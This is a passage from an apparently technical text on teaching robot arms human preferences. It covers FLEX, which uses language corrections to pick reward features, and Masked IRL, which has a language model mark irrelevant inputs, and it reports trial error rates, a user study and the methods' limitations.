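FLEX performed best or tied for best every time, as expected, because the situations were designed around its three edits. The experimenters also tested each edit separately 105 times. Adding failed in 8.6% of trials, generalising in 5.7% and masking in 3.8%. If these errors are independent, about one in six corrections that use all three edits will include a mistake.

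A second test used a simulated seven-jointed arm and a series of five corrections. In the coffee version, the person first mistakenly tells the robot to go near a bowl, then asks it not to spill on the laptop, and later withdraws the instruction about the bowl. Next, a phone lies in the same place as the laptop. A robot that has learned only to avoid laptops avoids both, so the person is satisfied. Then someone removes the laptop, and the robot carries the coffee over the phone. FLEX learned the true preference after one or two corrections and kept performing well, while the other methods got worse as they accumulated irrelevant or narrow features.

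The phone example also shows the weakness of relying on the person to notice a wrong feature. She reacts to what the robot does, so she has no reason to correct the feature until the scene changes and the robot makes a mistake.

Twelve people then corrected the simulated arm in their own words. They rated FLEX above the adding-only method for doing the task as they wanted (p = 0.035), understanding their intent (p = 0.006) and avoiding unintended changes (p = 0.047). When the experimenters combined these corrections with expert demonstrations on a real arm, FLEX again learned the right reward by the end of the series. The experimenters assigned the preferences and showed participants a movement that satisfied those preferences so, as in the study of feature traces, participants didn't have to work out their own.

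FLEX still depends on its designer's choices. Each object comes with a list of properties, such as "metal" and "electronic", and the model may generalise only over these. If the phone isn't listed as electronic, the broader feature won't include it. The example code for the arm is a hinge on the hand's horizontal distance, with a radius of 40 cm. If the model copies it, the feature has the same limits as a hand-designed hinge.

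The example code also averages over all matching objects. In the earlier example, a weight of 0.6 on a 30 cm hinge kept the cup 30 cm from the laptop. If someone puts a phone at the far end of the table, the average halves the laptop's contribution, and the cup passes 15 cm from the laptop.

Using language has two further limits. The model's general knowledge helps little with personal or unusual preferences, such as wanting the cup on the left because of a sore right arm. A correction such as "Stay even further away from the laptop" is mostly about the weight, but FLEX uses corrections only to choose features.

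### Marking irrelevant inputs

A language model can also help train a neural cost function without writing any features. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) gives a language model an instruction, such as "Stay away from the laptop", and a description of the robot's 19 numerical inputs, which are the position and orientation of its hand and the positions of the table, laptop and person. The model marks each input as relevant (m_j = 1) or irrelevant (m_j = 0).

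Deleting the irrelevant inputs would be simple, but if the model makes a mistake, the cost network loses information it needs. Hwang and colleagues instead keep every input and add a penalty to the training loss:

Σ_j (1 − m_j) · |c(s with noise added to input j) − c(s)|

For example, if the person's position is irrelevant and changing it at random moves the cost from 4 to 6, the penalty is 2. The network can avoid the penalty by ignoring her position, but it can still use the position if the demonstrations provide strong evidence that it matters.

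In simulated tests on carrying a coffee mug, a network that received the instruction but no marks needed on average 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do as well as one that used marks. Deleting inputs based on the marks worked well when the marks were perfect but poorly when the model produced them.

Vague instructions made the marks less accurate. When an instruction was just "Stay away" or "Table", a language model first compared the demonstration with the shortest path and tried to complete the instruction. It found the right meaning 76% of the time.

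| Instruction | Share of marked inputs that were relevant | Share of relevant inputs that the model marked |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 79% | 100% |
| Vague | 53% | 91% |
| Vague, then completed by the model | 71% | 88% |

Completing the instruction removed many irrelevant inputs, but it also lost a few more relevant ones. Losing a relevant input is the more harmful error, because training then penalizes the network for using an input that matters.

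Hwang and colleagues also tested the method with 1,200 demonstrations by two experts on a real arm. For preferences the network had not trained on, they used each learned reward to choose the best of a set of recorded movements. The gap between the chosen movements and the best available was 45% smaller with the model's marks than without marks. This is an easier test than planning new movements.

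The marks only narrow down the inputs that the designer has provided. The instruction can indicate that something matters, and the demonstrations can show how much, but neither adds an input. If someone says "Be careful when it's full", the language model has no input to mark, because none of the 19 numbers represents how full the mug is.
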